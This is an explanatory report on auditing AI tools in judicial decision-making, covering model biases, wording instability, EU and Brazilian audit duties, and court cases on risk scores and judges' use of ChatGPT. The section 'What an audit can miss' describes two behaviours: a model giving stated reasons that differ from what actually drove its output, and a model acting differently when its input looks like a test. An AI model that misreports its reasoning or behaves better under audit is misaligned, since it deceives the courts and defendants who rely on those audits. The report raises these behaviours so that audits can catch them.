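*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for biases that psychologists have found in people. One is the tendency to think better of people's character because someone has wronged them. In one example, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. People rate the student's character about 0.5 points higher on a nine-point scale if the classmate broke the iPad. The models rated it 0.5 to 1.9 points higher.

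Prestige mostly affected the models less than it affects people:

| What changed | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| A prestigious company is sued for discrimination | Three times the damages | 1.6 to 3 times the damages |
| An embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Eight months longer | 13 months longer in one model, little difference in three |
| An expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence 1.5 points likelier on a ten-point scale | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

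These results are only suggestive, because Liu averaged just ten answers per prompt and the answers varied widely. Gemini's damages awards, for example, ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Encouragingly, models did not rate a sexual assault victim less favorably for having first consented to intimacy and then asked to stop. But only two models answered both versions of that case, and both gave the victim the top score of nine every time, so the scale's upper limit may have hidden a difference. It is also debatable whether a doctor's status is irrelevant when he steals from his patients, since he may have abused a greater trust.

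The order in which a system reads the evidence should probably never affect its judgment. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on simplified criminal cases, varying whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came first. The order affected GPT-4o's judgments of guilt more than GPT-5.2's, and rewriting the prompt did not reliably remove the effect. A court can at least run every case file with the evidence in both orders and show the judge when the answers differ.

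The researchers also varied whether the model had to give an interim view of guilt before its final one. This affected both GPT-4o and people, but in different ways. The human result matters for courts that have judges enter a provisional decision before seeing the software's advice, because writing down an early view may itself change the final one. A court should include this step when it tests the tool with judges.

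### Answers that change with the wording

A model can treat every group alike and still be unreliable. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein repeated other scholars' experiments in using language models to interpret legal texts. One concerned a prenuptial agreement under which the length of the marriage depended on when a spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. In the original experiment, an OpenAI model favored the second filing by more than 100 to 1, but a later version of that model favored the first by more than 2 to 1.

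Small differences in phrasing also changed the answers. When the later model began its answer with "the ___ filing", it was twice as likely to choose "first" as "second". When it began with "the date of the ___ filing", it was five times as likely to choose "second" as "first". When the researchers made the question multiple-choice, versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 mostly picked option A, whichever date that was. The researchers also asked ChatGPT the American judge's trampoline question again and got the opposite answer.

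In a larger test, Carissa Chen put 100 interpretive questions to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries, according to Harvard Law School's account of its panel on AI and legal interpretation. Some models changed their answers within a few months. Irrelevant remarks also affected answers. For example, telling a model that red is the best color in the world influenced whether it called a tomato a vegetable.

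Chen suggests using this instability to test whether a meaning is clear. If many models give the same answer however the question is worded or the options are ordered, as they do when asked whether a car is a vehicle, the meaning may be clear. Agreement between models isn't enough by itself, because GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 agreed on option A for no good reason.

The models that Grimmelman and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and newer ones may be much steadier. But their results on model versions are a good reason to repeat an audit after every update. If a supplier replaces the model, the court no longer has an audited system, even if the product's name is the same.

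### What an audit can miss

A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. If it gives a man a longer sentence because he is registered in a rural area, its explanation may mention only the seriousness of his crime. A swap test can reveal this, but only if the auditor thinks to change his registration. The auditor can also test the stated reasons directly. If the model's stated reason for recommending jail is that the defendant threatened a witness, the auditor can delete the threat from the file and run it again. If the model still recommends jail and gives a new reason, the threat probably wasn't decisive.

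A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Files that match a famous experiment or look invented could reveal the test. Liu changed the names, settings and numbers in published experiments so that models would not repeat answers from their training data. A court can go further by mixing real closed files into the daily work that passes through its ordinary software. This makes the test harder to detect, but the court can't prove that the model didn't detect it.

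Passing an audit doesn't show that the stated value was right. On PATTERN's general scale for men, being under 26 adds 35 points, while being over 60 adds none. A score of 55 counts as high risk, so age alone gives a young man nearly two-thirds of that score. Even if the tool were perfectly calibrated for every race, a deontologist would still object to giving youth that much weight.

*Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) makes a similar argument about legal meaning. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park, and a model perfectly predicts whether most people would call a baby stroller a vehicle. Pruss and Allen argue that a judge would still have to make a value judgment about what the rule should cover, and that polling the public, or using a model in its place, would not give her answer democratic authority. A textualist judge might reply that the public's understanding is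 what the law enacted, and an audit of the model's accuracy can't settle that dispute.

### Audit duties in the EU and Brazil

The EU's duties for high-risk judicial AI were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them that year. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight are otherwise unchanged.

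Brazil's courts already have audit duties under Resolution 615/2025 of the National Council of Justice, which took effect in 2025.

| | EU AI Act | Brazil's Resolution 615/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk court systems | From December 2027 | Already in force |
| Main responsibility | The system's maker, with some duties for the court | The courts, under the council's supervision |
| Tools that draft rulings | High-risk | Low-risk if the judge directs and finalizes the text |
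| Checks for bias | The maker must examine its data and reduce harmful bias | The court must correct discriminatory bias, or stop using the system if it can't |
| Later checks | Monitoring, and a new assessment after a substantial change | Regular audits and continuous monitoring of high-risk systems |

Brazil's rule on discriminatory bias works as a side constraint, because a court may not use time savings to justify keeping a biased system. PATTERN's reviewers had no such rule. But Brazil puts drafting tools in the category with lighter requirements, even though an unnoticed bias could spread fastest through them. Auditors also need records, and in late 2025 many Brazilian courts were not keeping them automatically.

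The EU regulates drafting tools more strictly, but makers of judicial AI can generally assess their own systems and have little official guidance on how to do so. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only delayed the problem. A court that wants to buy a drafting tool before December 2027 can write the duties into its contract, including a swap test on the court's own files and notice of every model update.

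## Letting the people affected challenge the system

Contestability means that a person affected by a decision shaped by AI can, in practice, find out about it, dispute it and get it overturned. An audit can find a fault that affects thousands of cases, but it rarely helps a person whose own file contains a mistake. That person needs a way to get the mistake corrected, ideally before going to jail.

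### What a person needs

A challenge can fail at any of six points.

| What the person needs | In a bail case | Main reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | He learns that the judge saw a risk score | Deontology: he can't answer a claim he doesn't know about |
| The inputs | He sees every fact the score used | Utilitarianism: he knows his own history, so he can find mistakes cheaply |
| An intelligible account | He learns how much each fact mattered | Deontology: the court owes reasons to a person it jails |
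| A chance to rebut | He can bring evidence before the judge decides | Both: it is his right, and early corrections prevent the most harm |
| A decision-maker able to change the result | The judge has the time and authority to depart from the score | Virtue ethics: she must also be willing to admit a mistake |
| A remedy | He gets a new decision and a corrected record | Both: it undoes a wrong and prevents the next one |

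The theories disagree most about what to do when challenges correct few errors. Suppose a county scores 10,000 defendants a year, and 200 of the scores contain a mistake that changes the advice. The county could spend $500,000 on having a lawyer go through each defendant's score with them, which would catch 120 of the mistakes, or on cleaning up its records, which would catch 160.

A utilitarian would clean up the records, unless the prospect of challenges also made clerks more careful. A deontologist would object that the other 40 people might go to jail on false information without a chance to dispute it. She would want the county to pay for the lawyers even if they caught only 20 mistakes, because the court owes a hearing to everyone it may jail, including the people whose scores are right.

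The utilitarian has a fair point that better records help everyone, while a system that waits for complaints mostly helps people who have a good lawyer and know how to complain. But records will always contain some errors, so a county that cleans them up still needs a way for defendants to object.

### Disputing a decision or disputing the tool

The burglary defendant could dispute one entry in his file by saying, "I was in court that day." He could also dispute a value built into the Public Safety Assessment by saying, "Being 22 shouldn't add two points."

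A judge can settle the dispute about the defendant's file with a single document. Settling the dispute about age takes data on thousands of people, a statistician and perhaps the results of an audit. It also takes someone with authority over the tool, because even if the bail judge ignores the two points in this case, the tool will still give them to the next 22-year-old.

Challenges to a tool's values belong mainly in appeal courts and legislatures, and a public defender's office can bring them more easily than one defendant can. A utilitarian has a strong reason to allow them, since one success can help everyone the tool scores. But they are slow, and a man facing four months in jail may be released before a court or legislature decides. The bail judge can still help him by checking whether she would detain him without the disputed points in his score.

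### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

The leading American case is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

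Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process in three ways. He couldn't check its accuracy because the developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. The score was also based on the behavior of a group, and it took his gender into account. His lawyer acknowledged that Loomis would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS, so this was mainly a challenge to the tool.

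The court ruled against him on all three points. On accuracy, it noted that he could have disputed any of the answers to the 21 questions listed in his report, including one that said police had arrested him 12 times. But he had no way to find out how much the twelfth arrest had added to his score.

The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to jail someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether that person can live safely in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry five written cautions, including that the tool's weights are secret and that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.

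These limits are hard to enforce. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score, and the supreme court accepted this. Almost any judge could say the same, and a defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on something improper. Permitted and forbidden uses are also hard to separate, because a judge who finds that an offender can't live safely in the community will usually send him to prison.

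The cautions also don't specify how far a judge should discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, then repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. Abrahamson would have required trial judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

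Loomis relied only on due process, so the case did not settle whether using gender violates the guarantee of equal protection. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2017, so it has not decided whether a court may sentence people with the help of a secret formula.

### Explanations and trade secrets in Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a much stronger right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A phone company had turned down a woman, known as CK, because of an automated credit assessment. The credit company cited trade secrets and refused to explain its assessment in more detail. What it had told her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the phone company's decision even harder to understand.

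The EU court held that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so the company can't just hand over a formula or list every step of the calculation. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much different data would have changed the result. For the burglary defendant, the explanation might be that his score for missing court would have been 2 instead of 4 if he hadn't missed the earlier hearing.

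The court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't have a general rule, as Austria did, that trade secrets override the person's right of access. In Wisconsin, by contrast, Northpointe did not have to show the weights to a judge, and their secrecy led only to a written caution.

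The EU court left the balance between secrecy and access to be decided case by case. It also left open the problem that a clear explanation can be false. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving CK the formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. Under the EU court's approach, a judge or regulator may have to check it for her.

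The ruling has limited direct use in courtrooms because it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and a judge who reads a score normally makes the final decision herself. Also, a separate EU directive, rather than the GDPR, governs how criminal courts handle data in prosecutions.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. Under the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, an organization that bases a decision about someone on a high-risk system's output must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, this applies even when a human makes the decision. A defendant could therefore ask a court what part a risk score played, but Article 86 doesn't itself provide an appeal or a new hearing.

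It isn't clear whether he can use the right yet. The Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026 still stands, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, and Article 86 is not in the chapter whose rules lawmakers postponed. But the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, so a court could argue that it has no high-risk systems to explain until those rules apply in December 2027.

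### A judge who asked ChatGPT

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court examined a judge's use of a language model. A mother had gone to court because her son's health insurer charged fees for his autism treatment and had not covered his travel to therapy. She won, and in January 2023 an appeal judge upheld the order in the boy's favor, copying answers from ChatGPT 3.5 into the judgment. According to a summary published by Ámbito Jurídico (2024), the judge had already made the decision and used ChatGPT to extend the arguments for it.

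The Constitutional Court asked whether a judge or a machine had decided the case, and whether the reasons might contain invented material or bias. It found no violation of due process. In the judgment, the judge set out his position, the law and a matching precedent, and resolved the dispute before turning to ChatGPT. He protected the boy's privacy by leaving personal data out of the questions, but did not fully meet the duties of transparency and responsibility.

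The court told judges to follow 12 principles, including human control and verification, and gave the judiciary's governing council four months to issue guidance. It did not have to rule on what should happen when a judge consults a model before deciding a case.

Its test is also easy to get around. The order of the paragraphs in a judgment doesn't prove the order in which the judge did the work. A judge could ask ChatGPT who should win, then write an analysis and put it first. The software's timestamps would be better evidence. The court could examine the use of ChatGPT only because the judge disclosed it. If courts overturn rulings whenever a judge admits using AI, judges will stop disclosing it.

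A later Colombian challenge succeeded because of a document in the case file. El Cronista reported that the defense in a sexual offense case found a draft conviction before the trial had finished. The draft assessed the evidence, included an 18-year sentence and showed signs of AI use. The Supreme Court of Justice upheld the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial. A conviction drafted before the end of the trial would be alarming even if a clerk had written it, so the case doesn't show that a challenge based on AI use alone would have succeeded.

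### Invented cases in Quebec

A judgment that cited nonexistent cases prompted Quebec's guidelines on generative AI. The newspaper *La Presse* reported that the judge had used AI to write the judgment. The guidelines don't require judges to disclose such use. As Lee points out, a losing party's only reliable sign of it may be a citation to a case that doesn't exist, and the party's own lawyer has to find that.

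If a judge relies on an invented case, the losing party has two possible grounds of appeal. If the principle the case supposedly supports is not the law, the judge has made a legal error. If the principle is correct, the losing party can still argue that the judge never checked it and may not have decided independently. Lee thinks the judgment would probably be overturned in that situation too, though she acknowledges that Canadian appeal courts read judges' reasons generously.

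The Quebec episode leaves open whether a correct decision should stand if it cites an invented case. A utilitarian might let it stand, because a second hearing with the same result costs money and delays other people's cases. A deontologist would say that the loser never received the real reasons she was due. A reasonable compromise would be to order a new decision when the invented case supported a point the parties disputed.

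Invented citations are also a poor long-term safeguard, because fewer will reach published judgments as models improve and courts check citations automatically. A model could still have decided the case, but the losing party would no longer have the best clue that it did.

### Suing the judge

T. Matthew Phillips sued a Nevada judge, Mari Parlade, in federal court, alleging that she had relied entirely on AI for a ruling in his family court case. Judges have absolute immunity from civil suits over their judicial acts, but Phillips argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act.

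On August 12, 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case. She wrote, in an opinion quoted in Reason, that issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function and that immunity applies even to acts done in error or maliciously. Yona reports in *No Can Sue* that Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, can't file the claim again. In its *Order to Show Cause*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada also required him to explain why it should not declare him a vexatious litigant, which could restrict his future lawsuits.

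The ruling means that Phillips could not sue Parlade over her alleged use of AI even if everything he claimed were true. The court did not decide whether she had used AI or whether a judge may lawfully do so. Volokh notes in Reason that a litigant can still raise the objection on appeal, in a petition to a higher state court or in disciplinary proceedings.

Judges' immunity from lawsuits has a good utilitarian defense. Every case has a loser, and judges who feared being sued by each one might favor whichever party was more likely to sue. Many deontologists could accept immunity too, if the loser has another way to hold the judge accountable for the ruling. But an appeal or a disciplinary complaint needs evidence, and a litigant who can't find out how the judge used AI may have none.

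### Correcting a missed court date

Suppose the burglary defendant never missed his hearing two years ago. He came to court, but staff had moved his case to another courtroom, and a clerk in the first one marked him absent. His challenge would go like this:

1. Discovery. Before the bail hearing, his lawyer gets the score and the facts behind it. She reads them aloud to him, and he tells her that he was there.
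2. Evidence. She asks for the records of both courtrooms. The second courtroom's minutes list him as present. If the records will take a day to arrive, she asks the judge to leave the missed hearing out of the score for now, because the court made the entry and can check it more easily than a man in a cell can.
3. Recalculation. The PSA's points are public, so she can work out the effect herself, using the New Orleans grid as an example.

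| | With the false entry | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-to-appear score | 4 | 2 |
| Points for new arrest | 4 | 3 |
| New-arrest score | 3 | 3 |
| Level on the grid | 3 | 2 |

4. Rebuttal. She shows the judge the minutes and the corrected level. The judge has to consider release afresh. It isn't enough to note that the defendant disputes the entry and keep the old recommendation on the screen.
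5. Remedy. The judge makes a new decision using the corrected score. If he has already spent a week in jail, she can release him but can't give the week back.
6. Repair. The court corrects the original record and tells every agency that copied it, or the same mistake will return the next time police arrest him. It also checks the other people whose cases moved that morning.

With COMPAS, his lawyer could do the first two steps but not the third. She could prove that the entry was false, but only someone with access to the secret weights could tell her whether correcting it changed the score. The PSA may lose some accuracy by being simple, but its simplicity lets a defendant's lawyer recalculate the score by hand.

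### When a language model drafted the reasons

Suppose a judge gives a defendant's file to a language model, asks for a draft decision and signs it after light editing. The decision keeps the defendant in jail because of "the nature of the charge and his overall history."

His lawyer may not know that a model was involved. Even if she does, she has no list of nine inputs to read to him, because the model was given the whole file, the court's standing instructions and the judge's prompt, any of which could have affected the draft. The phrase "overall history" may or may not include the missed hearing, and the reasons a model states may not be what produced its output.

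She can't recalculate the result either. She could ask the court to remove the false entry and run the model again, but the model's output can vary even when the file stays the same. Suppose the model recommends jail in 14 of 20 runs with the entry and 9 of 20 without it. That gap could be due to chance. A few hundred runs would show the entry's effect on the model more clearly, if the court still had the same version, but they wouldn't show what the judge would have done with a different draft.

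Rebuttal also becomes less useful, because if the judge tells the model that the missed hearing was a mistake, it can produce equally fluent reasons for keeping the defendant in jail that rely on something else. The judge should therefore reconsider the decision without the model, or pass it to a colleague who hasn't seen the draft. On appeal, the defendant faces the presumption that judges decide independently, and the higher court will normally see only the final reasons.

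Courts could make such challenges easier by telling the parties whenever a model helped with the analysis and automatically saving the prompt, the model version, the draft, the judge's edits and the time of each step. The log would show whether the judge had reached a view before asking for the draft, which the Colombian court had to infer from the order of the paragraphs.

Judges can reasonably object to releasing the log, since their clerks' memos stay private and they need privacy to test ideas they may reject. The EU court's treatment of trade secrets suggests a compromise. When a party gives a plausible reason to doubt that the judge decided for herself, another judge could read the log in private and decide how much to release. For example, the judge's written reasons might repeat a false court date that the defense had already disproved. The reviewing judge could then check whether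 anyone had told the model about the correction.
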